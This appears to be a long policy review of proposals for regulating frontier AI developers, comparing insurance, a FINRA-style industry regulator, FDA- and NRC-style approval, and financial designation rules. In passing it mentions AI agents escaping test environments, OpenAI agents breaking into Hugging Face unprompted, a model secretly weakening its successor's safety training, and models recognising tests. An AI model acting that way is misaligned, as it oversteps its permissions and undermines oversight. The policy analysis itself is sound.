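Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout reviews the evidence on whether insurers do enough to outweigh this, and finds that it depends heavily on the kind of insurance. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.)

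In one American study, drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. Insurance against large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, also seems to make those accidents less common, while insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made it worse. Other insurers have mainly helped clients avoid lawsuits. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, and some employment insurers coached companies on how not to be sued rather than how to treat staff better.

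Trout finds that insurers try hardest to reduce losses when they have a few clients with very large policies, and that mutual and specialist insurers do this best. A narrow insurance mandate for AI developers would meet these conditions. Clear rules that make developers pay for harm regardless of fault would also help, because there would be less to gain from legal manoeuvres. But insurers struggle to reduce losses from deliberate misuse, which is among the gravest AI risks.

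Weil compares insurers with the auditors that developers might otherwise hire. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil fears that developers would choose lenient auditors, as sellers of mortgage securities chose lenient credit-rating agencies before 2008. An auditor that misses a danger may damage its reputation, but an insurer has to pay the claim. For this reason, fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment backed the American testing laboratory UL in 1894.

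This advantage disappears in the largest disasters. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses $2 billion whether the damage is $5 billion or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect extreme risks. He proposes requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments, holding them accountable for false ones, and adding public oversight of the dangers they don't price. Weil also expects the precautions that prevent smaller losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, to reduce the extreme risks. That seems likely for AI agents that escape their test environments, but less likely for AI help with a biological weapon, because there may be no earlier series of small losses to alert insurers to the danger.

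Weil would have courts address those risks by awarding punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. In the opening example, the developer does not expect to pay for $45 billion of the harm it risks each year. If the same carelessness had a 10% chance of causing a near miss, the court would have to award $450 billion to make up the difference, which would take almost everything the developer owned. At a 50% chance, $90 billion would be enough. The method therefore works best when near misses are common and are discovered, but such large awards would give developers a strong reason to hide them. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability is inadequate for frontier AI and in some ways perverse. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the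 power to investigate and reduce the risks before any harm occurs.

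## The case for an industry-run regulator under government supervision

Ramakrishnan calls for experts to investigate before any harm occurs, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. An industry-run regulator would use some of those people to write and enforce safety rules, and a government agency could overrule them. Its supporters take FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American securities brokers, as their model.

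### How FINRA works

The SEC has overseen securities markets through self-regulatory organizations (SROs) since 1934, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Stock exchanges are SROs, and a company that wants to list its shares can choose among exchanges with different rules. But every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, so more than 3,000 competing firms follow the same rules.

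FINRA drafts those rules, which cover areas such as fraud, record-keeping, customer protection and the supervision of employees. The rules are legally binding on members. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale revision must first go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to a rule or delete part of it.

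FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay its customers, suspend it, or bar it from the business permanently. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

### Conduct rather than solvency

Most of this work concerns how brokers behave towards their customers and the market. A bank's prudential supervisor, by contrast, works to keep the bank from failing. Brokers must hold some liquid capital, but the SEC sets the basic requirement and FINRA checks that firms meet it.

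The AI proposals therefore borrow FINRA's structure but very little of its content. A typical FINRA case might involve a broker cheating a customer. The customer can complain, FINRA can punish the broker afterwards, and money can usually repair the damage. An AI body would have to act before a model's release, because a fine cannot undo a biological attack. Even an excellent record of catching dishonest brokers would be weak evidence that a similar body could tell whether a model is dangerous.

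Thomas wants the structure mainly because competition pushes developers to weaken their safety practices. Anthropic had recently given up a safety guarantee for new models because competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI had cut its testing time under the same pressure. Compulsory membership would hold every developer to one standard. A law creating the SRO could also let rivals agree on safety measures without breaking antitrust law.

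### How the idea reached the White House

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published this proposal in April 2026. In early June, President Trump issued an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The review was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

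That same month, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the demands were excessive given the safety issues officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the government had lifted both sets of restrictions by the end of July, after informal negotiations. The episode gave developers a reason to prefer a regulator with known rules and a right of appeal.

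Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later required to deploy models in the United States. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, and Hassabis hoped to have the body working by the end of the year.

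Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. The proposed AI regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and the AI industry would help set its safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Claims Journal, which carried the report, said it was unclear which tests the regulator would require or what the SEC would do.

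### Where the plan stands in December 2026

The administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On September 29 the White House announced something much weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

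- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

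The federal approach still appears to be voluntary. In early December, the Common Dreams opinion article *The Price of Deregulation* (2026) criticised Washington for asking AI companies to police themselves. The accord is self-regulatory, like an SRO, but it lacks compulsory membership, penalties and a supervisor that approves the standards.

A voluntary SRO could still be a first step. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, and suggests building the testing system before making membership compulsory. Thomas proposes a more forceful version. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed them. A developer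 with few government customers could still refuse, so Thomas thinks a full SRO needs an act of Congress.

### Who would have to join

Thomas's July article contains the most detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for any organisation with a model trained using 10^26 or more operations. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market have reached that level. The developer of Mehta's hypothetical Model X, which was trained using 3 × 10^26 operations, would have to join even though only its own researchers use the model.

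A fixed threshold for computing power is easy to check, but it can miss capable models. If a rival matched Model X with a quarter of the computing power, it would need only 7.5 × 10^25 operations and would stay outside the SRO unless it also had a larger model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that many earlier thresholds would not have captured the first "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run.

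Thomas would have the government supervisor update the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. Members would not control the threshold, because they could set it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate companies that had clearly arranged their affairs to avoid the rules. That power would not cover the efficient rival in the example, which has not tried to avoid the rules, so the capability test matters more than its place in the plan suggests.

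### Deadlines and a government backstop

Left alone, an SRO would have little reason to keep improving its rules. Thomas expects it would write one set that satisfied the law and then stop. The proposed remedy combines powers from two existing systems. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot punish an inadequate response. The SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. The AI supervisor could request a rule by a deadline set by law and impose its own if the SRO did not respond adequately.

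Suppose AI agents escape from several developers' test environments, and the supervisor gives the SRO 90 days to propose a rule on containment. The SRO proposes a duty to take "reasonable care". The supervisor could reject that and write its own rule requiring, for example, that developers cut test systems off from the internet. It would have to give reasons and stay within the SRO's legal remit, and a developer could challenge the rule in court.

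This threat works only if the supervisor can write a rule, and the main argument for an SRO is that government lacks the expertise. But even a poor rule may be enough. A crude ban on internet access would disrupt legitimate tests, so developers would have a strong reason to offer something better before the deadline. A larger worry is that a lawsuit over whether the SRO's answer was "adequate" could take longer than the 90 days.

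The April version of Thomas's proposal had a fast track like FINRA's, which would have let small changes, such as new test questions, take effect immediately. For constitutional reasons, the July version requires the supervisor to approve every new rule. If a change to a test counts as a new rule, much of the fast track's speed is lost. With the fast track, however, a developer could release a model under a loosened test before the supervisor reversed the change. Congress could prevent this by limiting the fast track to changes that make the tests stricter.

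### Examinations and penalties

The SRO's examiners would look at a developer's choice of training data, its training methods and its monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including internal deployment. The people who designed the tests would not enforce them.

In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to submit the results of further specified tests. If those results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or not release the model. If examiners suspected a violation and the developer disagreed, they would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal rulings would be rare, and a developer could appeal one to the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court. The SRO would mostly use lighter penalties, such as extra testing or closer monitoring. The supervisor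 would concentrate on major violations that called for large fines or suspending a model already in use.

Thomas expects members to favour enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. A rule usually burdens some developers more than others, so at least one will usually gain from strict enforcement. But rivals can also gain by overlooking one another's violations. In 1994, researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing them. A dozen AI developers could reach such an understanding more easily than hundreds of dealers did, so Thomas's other safeguards seem more dependable: a legal duty to enforce the rules, penalties for the regulator if it neglects that duty, and a government supervisor that can prosecute developers directly.

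### Foreign and open-weight models

Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules but could not vote on them. Their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules. The law would instead bind companies in the United States that provide access to foreign models, such as cloud hosts. These companies could offer a foreign model only after the SRO had certified the American version.

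Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, need a different arrangement because the original developer may have no reason to cooperate. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. A company that deployed one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not removed its safeguards through further training. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could propose fixes and pay for another test.

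This would influence what banks, hospitals and software companies use. It would do little to stop a person who downloads an unregistered model to build a weapon, and Thomas accepts that no scheme can stop a determined user. In the long term, Google proposes that countries test their own developers' models and recognise one another's approvals.

### Capture and the limits of self-regulation

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026), of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, thinks a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. Steele fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, similarly complains that developers are raising the alarm about AI while asking for more room to regulate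 themselves. Wilkins wants public oversight that includes workers and civil society.

Both criticisms apply to the September accord, but they are less damaging to Thomas's plan, in which the supervisor approves the rules and can replace them. Thomas also argues that compliance would not keep new competitors out, because training a frontier model already costs billions. Having only a dozen members could make public oversight easier, since each would get far more attention than FINRA can give a typical broker among thousands, who once included Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud. But each of the dozen companies would also have far more political influence than an ordinary broker.

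Thomas's SRO would cover catastrophic risks but not subjects such as job losses and copyright. This fits Steele's view that an SRO should have a narrow role, but Congress would then have to deal with the other subjects separately. If Congress treated the SRO as its answer to AI in general, Steele's main fear would come true, however well the SRO did its own job.

### Whether the Constitution allows it

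Congress may not delegate its legislative power to a private body, as the court restated in *Bill Walmsley v. FTC*, a challenge to the national horse-racing authority. But private bodies can help to regulate if public officials keep the final say. Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that loose government control lets a private body exercise public power without enough accountability, while tight control brings back the delays that an SRO was meant to avoid, because of the approvals and appeals it requires.

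Securities regulation has moved steadily towards tight control. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", ready but preferably unused. By 1975 Congress had found enough gaps in self-regulation to give the SEC much more power to review, change and write rules. Frazier accepts that some of this shift was justified. Thomas's supervisor would have similar powers from the first day. That makes the plan easier to defend in court, but it also supports Frazier's doubt that the plan would be fast.

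The courts may require still more government control. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through an expedited process. In a preliminary ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the firm had a chance to obtain full SEC review, but it let the process continue. Expulsion would have ended Alpine's securities business, and an order blocking a frontier model could similarly cost a developer billions of dollars.

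Letting a broker like Alpine trade for a few more months during an appeal usually does limited harm, but releasing a dangerous AI model during an appeal could do permanent harm. Keeping a safe model off the market for those months would also be costly. Frazier suggests that Congress set deadlines for the review and decide in advance whether a developer may deploy a model under temporary safeguards while it appeals.

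Frazier would also split the SRO into several "mini-FINRAs". One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, but an agency would either make any decision to fine a developer or block a model, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

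This division gives coercive power to the bodies whose use of it the courts are most likely to accept, and each agency would already know its subject. But a general model would need approval from several bodies, and some dangers would fall outside every body's remit. For example, a model secretly weakening its successor's safety training is neither a biological risk nor an ordinary cyberattack, so CAISI's minimum standard would have to cover it.

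### Secrets, trust and measurement

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July article by three policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that choosing the FINRA form was the easy part. It identifies several problems that FINRA has either never had or never fully solved. For instance, industry funding creates a conflict of interest, which the article compares to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008.

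Secrecy may be the hardest problem for an industry-run AI regulator. Its tests would produce information that was itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. Its access to every developer's unreleased models would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies took it over to protect it, it might stop serving the public. But if it avoided sensitive subjects, an adversary might discover a dangerous capability before the United States did. Thomas's plan to borrow developers' staff for the committees that draft the rules would bring in scarce expertise, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak secrets.

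Other countries would have to trust the results too. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier argues that they are more likely to accept independent evaluation than a process run solely by the American government. Allies are also likely to hesitate over an American body funded by industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Together, these views suggest that Google's system of mutual recognition would need an evaluator more independent of developers than either Google's name for the body or FINRA's example guarantees.

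The article also warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate issued on one date is little evidence about a system that keeps changing. Ball notes that developers already update some models almost weekly. If every update needed a 30-day review, examiners would never catch up, so they would have to judge how a developer handles changes rather than certify each version.

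The experts' first recommendation is to separate three jobs: defining what "safe" means, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. Industry could pay for the tools but would have no financial influence over the definition. Thomas would have one organisation draft and enforce the rules, with different staff for each, which is simpler but leaves both under the same board.

### Ball's voluntary alternative

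Ball would let developers choose whether to take part. The government would authorise several private bodies, each of which could certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. They would examine the whole company rather than one model at a time.

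| | FINRA | Thomas's SRO | September accord | Ball's certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Compulsory above 10^26 operations | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who writes the standards | FINRA, with SEC oversight | The SRO, with its supervisor's approval | The companies, at regular meetings | Competing private bodies |
| Penalty for a serious breach | Fine, suspension or permanent bar | Fine or suspension of the model | None in law | Loss of protection from lawsuits |

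Competition between regulatory bodies could reveal better ways to test models, whereas a single SRO might repeat the same mistake for every developer. But competition could also reward the most lenient body, as Weil fears it would with auditors. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Some schemes of this kind give members a reason to watch one another: if one member's failure causes the government to withdraw the body's authorisation, every member loses its protection. Thomas replies that this pressure is weak in a body with few members, and that requiring a large membership would bring the scheme close to an SRO.

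Because the scheme is voluntary, it also has to be worth joining. Suppose certification would cost a developer $350 million a year, mostly through delayed releases. A developer that expects to pay $200 million a year in lawsuits over misuse would stay out, but it would join if stricter courts raised that figure to $500 million. Ball's scheme therefore works best where liability is already strong, and a developer that joins escapes some of the financial pressure that the insurance proposals rely on.

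The protection covers only misuse by customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had told them to, so certification might not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit.

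## The case for approval before release, as with medicines and reactors

Certification is optional under Ball's scheme, and a developer without it can still release its models. Medicines and nuclear reactors follow the opposite rule. A company cannot sell a new drug or start a new reactor in the United States until a federal agency has judged it safe enough. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed plan for applying this rule to frontier AI, calls it approval regulation. The company has to supply the proof, through experiments on the product itself. Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a book on the power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined the same idea with Carson Ezell in a 2024 paper called *An FDA for AI?*

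### Why permission should come first

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid version of a common strep drug. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but had not tested whether the drug was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

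FDA inspectors could collect the remaining bottles, but nobody can recall an AI model whose files have spread. If a harm is both enormous and permanent, action is useful only before the product is released, or even before it is built.

Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model three weeks before the safety tests are finished. To stop this, a supervisor bound by the 2026 bank rule would have to show that severe harm was likely, and a 2% chance would not be enough. Under an approval system, the developer would have to wait until it had shown that the model was safe.

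Suppose a three-month review before release costs $5 billion in delayed benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the review is worthwhile only if it would catch more than half of such dangerous models. If the possible damage is $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 5%. The case for approval therefore gets stronger as the possible damage grows, provided the tests can catch some dangerous models.

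### How medicines win approval

A drug company studies dosing and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. It then tests the drug on people in stages, starting with a small group to find a safe dose. The final trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company sends all the results to the FDA, whose reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug, according to *Certified Safe*.

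The FDA approves a drug for a stated use and weighs its benefits against its harms for that use. Side effects that are acceptable in a cancer treatment would rule out a headache pill. After approval, the agency monitors reports of side effects and can act if the drug proves more dangerous than it appeared in trials.

This kind of approval is slow. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He says AI models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the software that leading AI companies produce.

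### How reactors win approval

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a reactor's design, construction and operation. Traditionally a company needed a permit to build and a separate licence to operate. It can now apply for both together, using a design the NRC has already certified, but it still can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the terms of the licence.

The NRC also has numerical goals. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. A common benchmark for the reactor itself is serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, or about one accident a century across 100 reactors. Estimates of these risks can be badly wrong, as the 1981 study of insurance premiums suggested, but they give the company and the regulator specific numbers to debate.

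Once the plant is running, NRC inspectors work there permanently, with their own offices on site. The three systems compare as follows:

| | Medicines | Reactors | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | One product, for a stated use | One facility and its operator | The whole firm |
| When they judge it | Before human trials and before sale | Before construction and before operation | Continuously, once the bank has a charter |
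| Who must prove what | The company, that benefits outweigh harms | The company, that the plant meets safety requirements | Usually the supervisor, that a practice is unsafe |
| Main evidence | Controlled trials on patients | Engineering analysis, tests and estimated accident rates | Accounts, loan files, internal papers and interviews |
| After approval | Reports of side effects, factory inspections, possible withdrawal | Resident inspectors, possible shutdown | Further examinations, orders, fines, possible closure |

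Each of these systems combines prior approval with ongoing supervision. A bank needs approval, in the form of a charter, before it can open, but regulators do not approve each loan. A reactor needs a licence, and inspectors then monitor it much as a permanent examination team monitors a bank.

### An approval process for AI

*Certified Safe* takes its steps mainly from a third industry, aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft after the manufacturer has tested prototypes on the ground and in the air. For AI, the process would cover any model whose planned training exceeded a large computing threshold:

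1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its capabilities will grow and shows that it has agreed safety and security measures in place. The regulator then authorises the training.
2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and lists the requirements for release, while the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
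4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The first step matters because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, even if the developer never releases it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would introduce this step gradually. At first, developers would only notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators already write. Eventually, some runs might need permission. According to the paper, this would add little burden because companies assess risks before such runs anyway. That is plausible for the paperwork, but waiting for permission could leave billions of dollars of a developer's chips idle.

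*Certified Safe* argues that AI suits approval before release for three reasons. Developers all build models in roughly the same stages, so the regulator would know when to step in. Few models would cross the threshold for review, so the regulator could examine each one closely. Developers would have a reason to share safety information, because they could not sell anything until they did.

The paper cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 as evidence that such a process works. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had certified. The agency had relied heavily on Boeing's staff to check the design, and an AI regulator with fewer experts than the developers would be tempted to rely on the developers' staff in the same way.

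### Where a model differs from a drug

A frontier model has no stated use. The same model may write software, advise patients and run a company's accounts, and its customers will find uses that the developer never considered. A regulator can't weigh benefit against harm for each use, so in practice it would have to look for a few catastrophic dangers and ignore the rest.

Rare dangers are also hard to test for. If a trial gives a drug to 3,000 patients and none of them dies from it, the true death rate is probably below one in 1,000. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. By the same rule, if testers send a model a million requests and get no dangerous answers, the failure rate is probably below three in a million, but a model that handles a billion requests a day could still give almost 3,000 dangerous answers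 daily. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers look for requests that the testers did not try, and some models, unlike drugs, can recognise a test.

*Certified Safe* accepts that nobody has yet written a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or designed reliable experiments to check each one. Amodei's account of Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy suggests that early lists will be poor. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such mistakes would be much harder for Congress to fix in a law than for a company to fix in its own policy, which it can rewrite fairly easily.

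The most serious gap is that a check at release would miss models a company uses internally, as supporters of permanent supervision teams point out. Requiring permission before training helps, but the developer could still start using the finished model before the regulator had approved it. *Certified Safe* lists this first among the obstacles to its plan. Catching it would be a job for supervisors, because the regulator would need people who could see what was running on the company's computers.

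### Licensing without a licensing law

The June 2026 executive order on frontier models rejected mandatory approval before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The paper also argues that the order's planned benchmark for dangerous capabilities is exactly what a mandatory system would need. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a system without authority under an existing law or a new one from Congress.

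Something close to licensing developed anyway. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models turned the voluntary reviews into a de facto licensing system. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. In October the government had still not published its review framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Developers therefore faced approval delays without a published standard to meet.

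### What Anthropic would let the government block

Amodei wants a legal power to block or reverse releases, modelled on the FAA. The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator review it.

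The framework offers lawmakers several ways to "block or deter" dangerous releases. In one, a government agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or not independent;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

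The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic's framework is less strict than Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, but the framework does not generally require developers to get permission before each release. It also suggests that, as a safeguard against abuse, the agency could be barred from acting on its own judgement of the risk. Under that option, if a competent evaluator with full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, officials who disagreed could not intervene. Wills wants supervisors to be able to act on their own judgement.

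Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own position. The financial thresholds partly answer this charge, because they exempt rivals that are still small.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is closer to approval in its timing but gives the government less power. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

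In a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology replies that an evaluator without a veto does not really control release. A developer that ignored a warning would risk reputational damage and perhaps a lawsuit, but neither would undo a catastrophe. Khan also notes that the deadline would weaken the system most when CAISI was busiest. A limited extension would be safer than automatic permission.

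The history of drug approval supports Khan on the deadline. Under the 1938 law, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Each request restarted the 60 days. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar deadline but no similar way to extend it.

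### ARI's examiners and verifiers

ARI would rely on examination rather than a licence for each model. The government would set minimum safety standards, and each developer would publish a safety framework that met them. Federal teams would test the models. A permanent oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would examine how each developer worked to judge whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

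Private verifiers could later take over some of the government's examination work, but only in subjects where the government had certified that there were enough qualified verifiers. In the first phase, government examiners would do all the work. In the second, a verifier chosen by the developer would examine the developer alongside the government. In the third, two verifiers would do most of the examining, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government would always carry out some examinations itself, and it alone would decide whether a framework was adequate.

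In an emergency, senior officials could halt development, internal use or release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That leaves the burden of proof with the government, as in banking. But ARI also wants each developer's framework to include conditions for stopping work, such as a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The developer would then have to wait until the dispute was resolved, as a drug company has to wait while a drug's safety is uncertain.

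The three plans would treat Mehta's Model X very differently. OpenAI's compulsory evaluation would not apply, because the developer never releases the model to the public, though outside assessors would periodically look at powerful internal systems. Under Anthropic's plan, the model could be in use for almost six months before it appeared in a risk report. ARI's plan counts internal use as deployment, so examiners could test Model X against the federal standards and find out what it was connected to.

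### Using approval and supervision together

Approval works best for a few large decisions, and supervision for everything in between. Suppose ten developers each build four major models a year and need permission twice for each, before its first internal use and before its public release. The regulator would make 80 decisions a year. If each developer also needed approval for a weekly update, that would add 520 more. It would be more practical to let supervisors decide which updates are important enough to need a new review.

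Each system would also help with the other's main weakness. Examiners who had watched a model's training would not have to rely on the file the developer submitted, and under an approval requirement they would not have to prove that harm was likely. ARI's plan could combine the two by adding one rule, that a developer needs permission before it first uses a new frontier model internally.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, also borrows from both traditions. It would place federal examiners inside the leading developers, as at banks and nuclear plants, and create a public scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level. The scale would follow the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It would give an approval agency some of the definite standards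 it now lacks.

The two systems would still compete for the same scarce experts, and a regulator with a queue of applications might move examiners off internal models to clear it. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. By that standard, a narrow approval requirement is less far-fetched than it was a year ago, because leading developers already submit models for government review and have changed or withdrawn some under government pressure.

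## Choosing which developers to designate, and testing them under stress

A government that wants permanent examiners or licences for AI has to decide which developers need them. Financial regulators similarly decide which firms are systemically important, partly by formula and partly by vote.

### How regulators designate a financial firm

For the international list of the most important banks, regulators score each bank on five equally weighted measures: its size, its complexity, its cross-border business, its links to other financial firms and how hard its services would be to replace. A higher score generally brings a larger capital surcharge.

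The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a nonbank firm if two thirds of the council's voting members, including the chair, agree. They must find that the firm's financial distress could threaten US financial stability, or that its activities could do so because of their size, concentration, connections or similar features. The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm and sets stricter standards for it.

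The law does not define such a threat, so much depends on the council's own guidance. In November 2023 the council made designation easier, and in March 2026 it proposed making it harder again. The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) explains the main differences:

| | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When the council can consider a single firm | Whenever that suits the risk | Only if regulating the risky activity across the industry is not enough |
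| Cost-benefit analysis | Not required | Required, and the benefits must justify the costs |
| Chance that the firm gets into distress | No assessment needed | The council assesses it, but need not find distress likely |
| What counts as a threat | Something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | An impairment that could do "severe damage" to the broader economy |

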